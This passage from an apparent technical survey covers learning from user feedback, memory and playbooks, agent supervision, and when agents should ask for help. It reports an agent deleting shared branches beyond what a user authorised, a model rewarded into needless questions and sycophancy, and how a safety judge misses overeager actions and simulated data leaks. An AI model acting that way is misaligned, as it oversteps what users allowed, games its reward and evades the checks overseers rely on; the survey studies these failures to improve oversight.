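| Reaction reader | A separate frozen model that sees the request and the user's reaction, but not the result | 40 |
| No training | – | 14 |

The figure for the reaction reader comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.

Models trained on their own judgments of success did well at first. Those without access to the user's words averaged 55 on day 7, close to the 62 of models trained on true outcomes, but all had declined by day 14. Five self-judging models that also received the user's words continued for a full year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5 on average, with three at zero, while a model trained on true outcomes was still at 61. Four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.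 Self-judging models accepted many failures as training examples, but the share of failures among those examples didn't clearly separate the better runs from the worse ones, so the cause of the decline remains uncertain.

Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so that they replied vaguely and gave up politely. The model bought nothing for one user, who thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the reaction reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence. On the first night, three of five runs trained on one to three such reactions. Those runs scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

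The collapse was so sudden partly because the models had learned little in the shop beyond completing a purchase instead of running out of steps. The collapsed models mostly stopped buying anything.

A third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, but the fifth collapsed after a single misread reaction. The other four declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty for models that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp suggests limiting the latter to two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

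A better reader can't help when users don't know whether the agent succeeded. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database that records whether the agent did the job. The reader correctly recognised sincere thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

A judge's lessons also get worse as the model does. If the model succeeds with probability s, and the judge accepts a share a of successes and a share f of failures, then

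share of failures among lessons = (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + s·a]

On retail tasks before training, the judge accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. At those rates, failures make up 7% of the training examples if the model succeeds 60% of the time, about half at the larger model's starting success rate of 11%, and about 70% at a success rate of 5%. Each decline in skill therefore makes the next night's training examples worse, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. On airline tasks, the judge did worse than chance, accepting 6% of successes and 30% of failures.

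After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on reactions solved 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Those trained on true outcomes fell to 13%. About three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, and they got worse at other tasks. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models trained on true outcomes solved 35% and those trained on reactions solved 2%.

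Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (Spearman correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The first night gives better evidence, because the models hadn't yet diverged. Seven of the 20 runs with a reaction reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

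The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most products, and a larger model might judge itself better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop. The comparison with true outcomes is imperfect because, with the other judges in the shop, the model got a second try at failed tasks and extra training on the difference. The results are a strong warning about unattended learning from small numbers of reactions, but they don't predict how fast a commercial model would decline.

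### What a release check has to measure

A release check can't reveal a fault in the reward if it relies on the same signal. Once training has found a way to earn hearts or thumbs up without helping anyone, a test that counts hearts or thumbs up will record an improvement. At least some of the evidence has to come from elsewhere:

| What to measure | Where the evidence can come from | What it could reveal |
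|---|---|---|
| Whether the task succeeded | Running the code, reading the database, expert checks of random cases | False booking claims and failures that users thanked the model for |
| What the model does more or less often | Counts of edits, questions, refusals, broken tool calls and farewells | Avoiding hard tasks or ending conversations early |
| Whether the model gives in to users | Questions with known answers, followed by pressure to change them | Sycophancy |
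| Whether it treats some users differently | The same request with different user descriptions | Manipulation of a small group |
| What happens later | Reverted edits, returned goods or continued use over weeks | Gains that don't last |

The counts should cover every request, including those that the training pipeline discards. Suppose an old version edits code in response to 800 of 1,000 requests, and users keep 600 of the edits. A new version edits in response to only 500 of 1,000 requests, and users keep 425. The share of edits that users keep rises from 75% to 85%, but the number they keep falls by 175. In some cases the new version may have been right to ask a question instead of editing, so reviewers would need to read a sample before deciding that the fall was a fault.

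*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy with three existing tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues checks whether the model takes the side that matches the user's stated beliefs, and Elephant checks whether it protects the user's self-image too much. Such tests might have caught the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's behaviour widely. They are less likely to catch a model that misbehaves with only a few people.

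Averages hide that kind of harm. If a model begins giving dangerous encouragement to 90% of a group that makes up 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only 1.8 percentage points. A random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four with people from the group. Testing 200 requests twice, once with a description of a susceptible user and once without, would make the difference obvious. But developers have to guess which descriptions matter, and Williams and colleagues' results suggest that the test requests should resemble those used in training, which outside evaluators usually can't access.

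Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each makes the model 0.1% worse on some measure, no single comparison is likely to show it, but the loss after a week is about 3.3%. Developers therefore need to compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the last release. Delayed effects can't appear within five hours, so a developer would have to keep some users on an older version for weeks to measure them.

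A test also loses its independence if developers use it to choose among dozens of candidates a week, because they will partly be selecting models that happen to suit its questions. Cursor limits this by regularly replacing CursorBench's tasks with new ones from its engineers' work. The task descriptions are also much vaguer than those in public benchmarks, with a median length of 390 characters, so they can test how a model handles an unclear request. But the tasks still come only from Cursor's engineers, whose requests may differ from its customers'.

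## Correcting a model without retraining it

Even a five-hour training cycle is too slow for someone who needs a mistake fixed now. That person can change what the model reads instead. A model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, and on its context, which is all the text in front of it when it writes. Adding a correction c to a request x changes the probability of an output y from

π(y | x) to π(y | x, c)

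while the policy π stays the same. Self-distillation trains this shift into the weights. Without training, the shift lasts only as long as the correction stays in the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in the same way: error messages and other feedback build up in the context, and the same frozen model then acts differently at the next step.

A correction can enter the model's context in three ways. The user can type it into the current conversation, the system can save it as a note and retrieve the note for later tasks, or someone can add it to a standing instruction file that the model reads at the start of every task.

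### One correction, several tasks

An analyst works for a company whose financial year starts in April. She asks a model for a table of sales by quarter, and the model puts April to June under Q2. She replies, "Use fiscal quarters. Ours start in April." The model redoes the table with April to June under Q1. Whether it keeps using fiscal quarters in later requests depends on where the correction was stored.

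| Task | What has to happen | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of this conversation | The model applies the correction to everything it writes | It fixes the table but not the chart, or the system shortens a long conversation and drops the correction |
| Next month's cost report, in a new conversation | The system finds the note and adds it to the context | Retrieval: a note filed under "sales table" doesn't match a request for "costs by period" |
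| A comparison with national output, which statisticians publish by calendar quarter | The system leaves the note out, or the model sees that it doesn't apply | Overgeneralisation: the model relabels the national figures |
| A report for the board | The stored notes agree | Conflict: a colleague has saved a note asking for calendar quarters |
| A report two years later | The note is still true | Staleness: the company now starts its year in January |

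A correction can fail even when it is in the model's context. In tests on social bias and toxic language, *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models tended to follow their own written reasoning over more helpful outside feedback.

A standing file avoids the retrieval problem but makes overgeneralisation more likely. Suppose 70 of 100 later tasks involve fiscal quarters and 30 involve calendar quarters, and the model uses calendar quarters unless told otherwise. If it always follows a file that specifies fiscal quarters, it gets 70 tasks right. With a retrieval system that finds the note for 80% of the fiscal tasks and wrongly adds it to 10% of the calendar tasks, it gets 56 + 27 = 83 right. If there are 90 fiscal tasks and 10 calendar tasks, it gets 90 right with the file and 81 with retrieval. A note that states its scope, such as "in reports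 on our own accounts", would do better than both.

### Storing corrections and edits

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a growing memory of corrections. The model stated how it understood each question along with its answer, so users could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. If GPT-3 took "What word is similar to good?" as a request for a word that sounds alike, the user could reply that "similar to" meant "with a similar meaning". The system stored the question with the reply. When a later question was similar enough to a stored one, the system added the stored reply to the new question.

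On questions about words, GPT-3 interpreted the request correctly 37% of the time without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with the most recent corrections, relevant or not, raised the figure to 80% and cost about three times as much as using the memory. On a word-unscrambling task, however, the most recent corrections worked as well as those retrieved from the memory (91% and 90%).

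Gains were smaller on moral judgements about everyday situations, where accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0% with one kind of feedback and from 34.4% to 45.2% with another. Two situations can involve the same principle without sharing any words, such as falsifying a time sheet and lying to one's parents about studying. With an ordinary retriever, accuracy with the second kind of feedback would have reached only 38.5%. All the corrections came from simulated users, who were always honest, and the system served one user at a time. Madaan and colleagues point out that a shared memory would need a way to handle conflicting or malicious notes.

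Users often fix a model's text without explaining why. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 infer the reason for each edit and store it as a short description, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, their method, CIPHER, retrieves the descriptions attached to the most similar earlier documents, combines them and adds the result to the prompt.

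They tested it with a simulated user over 200 documents per task. The user wanted a different style for each kind of document, such as playful storytelling for news articles and bullet points for Wikipedia pages, but the model never learned which kind it had. The table counts the fragments of text that the user inserted, deleted or replaced:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
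| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference, supplied each time | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by almost a third for summaries and almost three-quarters for emails. Applying one preference to every document led to 20% more editing of summaries than no learning at all. Applying one preference this way overgeneralised, even though every edit reflected what the user really wanted for that document.

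CIPHER also often matched documents to the wrong preference. For summaries, the preference it used was closer to the correct one than to the other four only 48% of the time. In a small test, three people edited 20 summaries to fit a stated preference. They changed about twice as much in CIPHER's summaries as in those written with the true preference.

### Whether feedback carries over to new tasks

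By 2025, developers could choose from several ready-made memory systems. Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MemoryBench*, tested whether such systems learn from accumulated feedback. They combined 11 datasets in English and Chinese, covering everyday, academic and legal tasks. A simulated user commented on a model's answers to four-fifths of the tasks, and each system stored these conversations. The systems then attempted the remaining fifth. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

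| System | Academic tasks | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| Keyword search over past messages | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Search by meaning over whole past conversations | 0.719 | 0.481 |
| A-Mem | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| Mem0 | 0.697 | 0.445 |
| MemoryOS | 0.621 | 0.429 |

The last three are specialised memory systems, and none clearly beat a model with no memory. Simple search did slightly better. Each column covers only about 240 test tasks, so the smaller differences mean little, but large gains from memory would have been visible.

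The comments helped when the model answered the same question again with the conversation still in its context, and its score rose on most datasets. That is an easy test, since the simulated user could see the reference answer and may have given parts of it away. Using comments on one task to improve another was harder. Ai and colleagues think the specialised systems treat all stored text as facts to look up, whereas feedback describes how well an attempt went. They also found that irrelevant memories can make answers worse. SLIFT, which sorts feedback before training on it, made larger gains on this benchmark, so the feedback did contain lessons that a system could apply to other tasks.

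### Playbooks that agents keep for themselves

Instead of storing whole conversations, an agent can extract lessons and keep them in a playbook, a standing file that it updates after each task. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on AI for Vietnamese education, writes the update as

Pₜ₊₁ = Apply(Pₜ, Δₜ), φₜ₊₁ = φₜ

where P is the playbook, Δ is a set of edits and φ stands for the weights, which don't change.

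Having a model rewrite its playbook after every task can erase most of the playbook's contents. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this in an earlier system on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the system's playbook was 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved without a playbook.

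Their own method, ACE, makes small edits:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which entries in the playbook helped or misled it.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, reviews the attempt and any feedback, and writes down lessons.
3. With a third prompt, it turns the lessons into new or revised entries.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no single step can erase everything.

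Each entry has a count of how often it has helped or done harm, which helps developers spot stale notes. The table shows accuracy with and without correct answers to learn from. The FiNER task is to label figures in financial documents with one of 139 categories, and the Formula task is to do financial calculations.

| Benchmark | When the playbook changed | No playbook | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
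|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Before the test | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Formula | Before the test | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Formula | During the test | 67.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| FiNER | Before the test | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| FiNER | During the test | 70.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% |

On AppWorld, the agent hardly needed the correct answers because running its code showed whether each step had worked. FiNER provides no such signal. Without correct answers, the model had to judge its own labels, and it was less accurate with a playbook updated during the test than with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can degrade the context.

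ACE reportedly reached 59.5% on AppWorld with updates during the test, while the earlier system reached 51.9%. But ACE had started with a playbook built on training tasks. When it started without one, it reached 56.1%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 51.9%.

Companies now use playbooks in their own engineering. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an agent that works on industrial recommender systems and records past errors with their causes and fixes, along with methods that have worked. But a single shared playbook brings back the overgeneralisation problem, because a rule that helps with one kind of task may harm another. *RIZZ* (2026) therefore keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for broader families and for all tasks. A rule moves to a broader playbook only when evidence from several groups supports it. The analyst's rule about fiscal quarters would stay with her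 company's accounts unless it also proved useful elsewhere.

### Correction from outside and self-correction

If a model could find and fix its own mistakes, people would have less to correct. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that asking the models of the time to review their reasoning, with no new information, did not improve their results. Valid feedback from outside did help, including the results of running code and answers from search engines or calculators.

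*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models struggled to locate mistakes in reasoning but could correct them once someone told them where the mistakes were. A reviewer who points out the faulty line in a calculation may therefore not need to supply the correct one.

The general claim in the 2023 title is now out of date. Models trained to reason at length check their work as they go, and o1-mini's high score on ProcessBench shows that such a model can find errors. But outside feedback still helps. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, even the stronger model resolved more of users' complaints when it could read them.

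Better reasoning will not close all of the remaining gap. A model can find an arithmetic slip by rechecking the sum, because everything it needs is in the context, but it cannot discover that a company's financial year starts in April if nothing it can read mentions this. Self-review is also riskier when its judgements accumulate. Two examples are ACE's decline on FiNER and the small models that Kongsilp retrained every night on their own judgements.

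Outside feedback also has to contain information about what to change, as "Use fiscal quarters" does. A question like "Are you sure?" shows only that someone may be unhappy. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that merely challenging a model's answer lowered its accuracy, since a model that gives way to doubt will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Correcting an agent while it works

Suppose the analyst has an agent build a whole quarterly report in 40 actions, and at action 5 it groups the months into calendar quarters. She can supervise it in three ways:

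| Supervision | When she could notice | Actions to redo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Action 5 | 1 | Up to 40 decisions, each of which needs attention |
| Watching and interrupting | Action 12, when the first chart appears | 8 | She has to be watching, and to understand what she sees |
| Reviewing at the end | Action 40 | 36 | She can't undo some actions, such as an email sent to clients |

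Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can have it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may come from the default settings, since people need time to discover that they can turn the prompts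 off. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

People are involved in a smaller share of an agent's actions on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

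Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks got harder, its pauses increased faster than people's interruptions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
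| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions added context or corrected something. If that share also holds for experienced users, who interrupted Claude in 9% of turns, they interrupted to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns.

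### Approval fatigue

Having people approve every action seems safest only if they read what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, enough time to see many approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue.

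The 93% acceptance rate isn't proof of inattention by itself, because most of the actions may well be fine. If 2 of 200 actions are harmful, a person who approves all 200 without reading the requests is right 99% of the time. That person gets almost no feedback that would encourage more care, and the acceptance rate would be much the same if they read every request.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a learned judge. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the judge. Its fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first blocked. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

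| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it deleted branches on a shared server. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

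In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified an action as dangerous but treated an earlier approval or a vague request as permission for it. This is a form of overgeneralisation. Like the rule about fiscal quarters, an approval has a limited scope, and the judge applied it too broadly.

When the judge blocks an action, the system adds the refusal and its reason to the agent's context, with an instruction to find a safer way. The block therefore works as a correction, and a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and turns to a person.

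### What usage data can't show

Anthropic's figures count interruptions, but they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Consider two groups of users who each oversee 100 turns, 10 of which contain a mistake that needs correcting:

| | Interrupted when needed | Interrupted when not needed | Mistakes missed | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9% |
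| Group B | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9% |

The logs would show the same rate for both. They also don't show what would have happened without an interruption, such as whether the agent would have noticed the problem itself two steps later. A missed mistake goes unrecorded unless someone discovers it afterwards.

Comparing beginners with experienced users has another weakness. People who find the agent frustrating may give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been better at supervising it from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests intervening less did no harm there, but the models, the product and the staff's habits were all changing at once.

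The same doubt applies to the agent's pauses. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Cursor's Composer learned to ask unnecessary questions when its reward made asking safer than editing. To measure timing, researchers would have to plant mistakes and gaps in realistic tasks, then record how many actions pass before the person interrupts or the agent pauses, and how often neither happens.

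## Deciding when to ask a person

A help request, in which the model pauses to ask a person something, takes up that person's time but can prevent a mistake that someone would otherwise have to notice and correct. According to decision theory, the model should ask when the expected gain from knowing the answer, called the value of information, exceeds the burden of asking.

### The value of an answer

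Suppose the analyst asks for sales by quarter, and the model can't tell whether she means fiscal or calendar quarters. The right table is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −5, because she may use it before she spots the problem. If the model is right about the likelier reading with probability p, and a question costs c, then

value of acting now = 10p − 5(1 − p)

value of asking first = 10 − c

Asking is better when c is less than 15(1 − p). At 70% confidence, acting now is worth 5.5 on average, so asking is better if c is less than 4.5. At 95% confidence, acting now is worth 9.25 on average, so asking is better only if c is less than 0.75.

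The value of asking depends on more than the model's confidence. If the model were about to email the table to clients and a wrong one would be worth −100, asking at 95% confidence would be worth up to 5.5. If the company's financial year started in January, both readings would give the same table, and the answer would be worth nothing however unsure the model was. Easy corrections also lower the value of asking. If the analyst could fix a wrong table with a short reply and get a result worth 8, a question at 70% confidence would be worth only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

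The rule also needs calibrated confidence, meaning that the model is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. Suppose asking a question reduces the payoff by 2, and the model is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time. Under the rule, it acts, which yields 5.5 on average when asking would have yielded 8. A model that is 70% confident but right 95% of the time asks needlessly and gets 8 instead of 9.25.

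Larger models don't reliably avoid this problem. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave models vague requests and had them rank 15 possible tasks after each turn, some with confidence scores. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning. Within a family, larger models ranked the intended task higher, but their calibration showed no consistent trend. The largest Qwen3.5 model was both confidently right and confidently wrong more often than the smallest.

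### Estimating the value of a question

Real requests rarely come with two neat readings and a known payoff for each. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model estimate these quantities as it works. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training:

1. The model writes several descriptions of what the user may want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
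2. It drafts some questions, simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and updates the scores after each simulated answer.
3. It estimates how good its action would be after each answer, averages these estimates, and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
4. It asks the best question if this value is higher than the value of acting immediately.

When users can correct the result afterwards, the value of acting includes the expected benefit of a correction.

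One test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, regardless of the effect on the answer, were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell. When GPT-5.4-mini was simply given more room to reason, it asked very few questions and its accuracy did not consistently improve.

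The second test, ADAPT, involves cooking for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose preferences it had seen as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked by about six points, but only matched it without examples of users' preferences. The examples therefore probably account for the lead, and REVOIR's smaller number of questions is better evidence for the rule.

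All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another. And because the model estimates the payoffs itself, an error about what users want can distort both sides of the comparison.

### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a threshold for asking a person without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five.

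To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. A situation's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. For a target success rate of 85%, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

0.85 × (400 + 1), rounded up = 341

Suppose the 341st score is 0.8. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two on the counter, the model might give the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options 0.10 between them. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one. If the model gave the plastic bowl 0.85, the robot would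 use it without asking.

The guarantee depends on the new situation coming from the same source as the 400 examples. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions when all the scores are ranked. The right option is in the set if the score falls in the first 341 positions, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or 85%. If the person then always picks the right option, the robot chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. This figure is an average over the possible choices of 400 examples. For a particular choice of examples, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold that makes the guarantee hold with 99% probability.

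A badly calibrated model makes the robot ask for help more often, but the guarantee still holds. GPT-3.5 had a bias towards the last two options on the list. In kitchen tasks, it still met the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. With PaLM 2 and human help, a real robot had the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to see or grasp things properly.

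For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. In a food-sorting task with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of trials. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same planning accuracy asked at 72% of steps.

KnowNo's guarantee, like that of *Cascaded Selective Evaluation*, holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another with unfamiliar appliances. Retraining the model changes its probabilities, so the developers would have to calibrate again on labelled data. Ren's team took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label 400 examples. KnowNo also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts as one failure against an 85% target, the same as putting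 an apple in the wrong drawer.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption about new cases by adjusting the threshold during use. The method aims to limit missed support, which is the share of cases needing help, meaning those where help would have improved the agent's output, in which the agent acted alone. The agent scores each case for how likely help is to matter and asks for help when the score passes the threshold. It also asks occasionally, at random, when the score is below the threshold, because it can only find out whether help would have mattered by getting it.

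When help makes a difference, the threshold moves by

−(η/p) × [ (1 − p) − α ] if the score was below the threshold, or +ηα if it was above

where α is the permitted rate of missed support, η sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of asking about a case below the threshold. With α and p both at 0.1 and η at 0.01, a low-scoring case where help mattered lowers the threshold by 0.08, and a high-scoring one raises it by 0.001. The first change is so large partly because the agent sees only a tenth of such cases, so each has to stand for ten.

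In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help much less often with this method than when it decided for itself, and it missed no more of the cases where help mattered. Because the method drops KnowNo's assumption, it keeps asking a small number of questions that look unnecessary. It also learns from the times it fails to ask when help matters, so it is suitable only where some of these failures are tolerable.

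### When one mistake is too many

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers agents that must avoid even one catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair, from a serious medical error to a crashed vehicle. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks therefore compound, as in Emadi's example of a 100-step task, so a low average error rate is not enough.

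The agent never observes how risky an action was. To learn anything from the mentor's answers, it has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that

| safety of the mentor's action here − safety here of the mentor's action there | ≤ L × distance between the two situations

where L is a constant. An action that the mentor chose in a nearly identical situation is then nearly as safe as the one the mentor would choose now.

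Even with this assumption, if the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero over time, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case. This is true even when the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. Suppose a task has a million steps, split into 10,000 groups of 100, with two possible actions in each group, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 groups and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action has an average 0.0025% risk of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of finishing the task without one is about 1 in 77,000.

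The positive result holds only if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn. The agent must know a class of candidate policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must not be so flexible that it can fit any set of answers. Plaut and colleagues express this limit on flexibility as a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. With VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't pick each one exactly.

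Under these conditions, the algorithm asks the mentor in two cases. It asks at random with a small probability, and uses the answers to give less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake from being very dangerous. As the task gets longer, both the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's and its rate of asking fall towards zero.

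The fall can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. With n = 1, halving the rate takes 64 times as many steps. With n = 10, it takes about 4 trillion times as many. An actual agent may do better than the bound, but the formula gives little reason to expect that an agent facing varied, high-stakes work could soon stop asking.

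The algorithm's second reason for asking, that a situation is unfamiliar, is also useful outside the theory. KnowNo asks when the model's probabilities are spread over several options, so it can fail to ask in a new situation where the model assigns one option a high probability. A test for unfamiliarity could catch such cases if the system can measure how similar two situations are. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to environments where an agent's actions can permanently change what happens later.

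### How early to ask

On a long task, the value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done, because a late answer can mean redoing most of it.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by controlling when agents received missing information. They used 84 task variants with something removed from the instructions, such as the goal (what to deliver) or an input (where to find the data). The agents couldn't ask questions. A message written as if from the user supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model typically needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agents had the detail from the start or never received it. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

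The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
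| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
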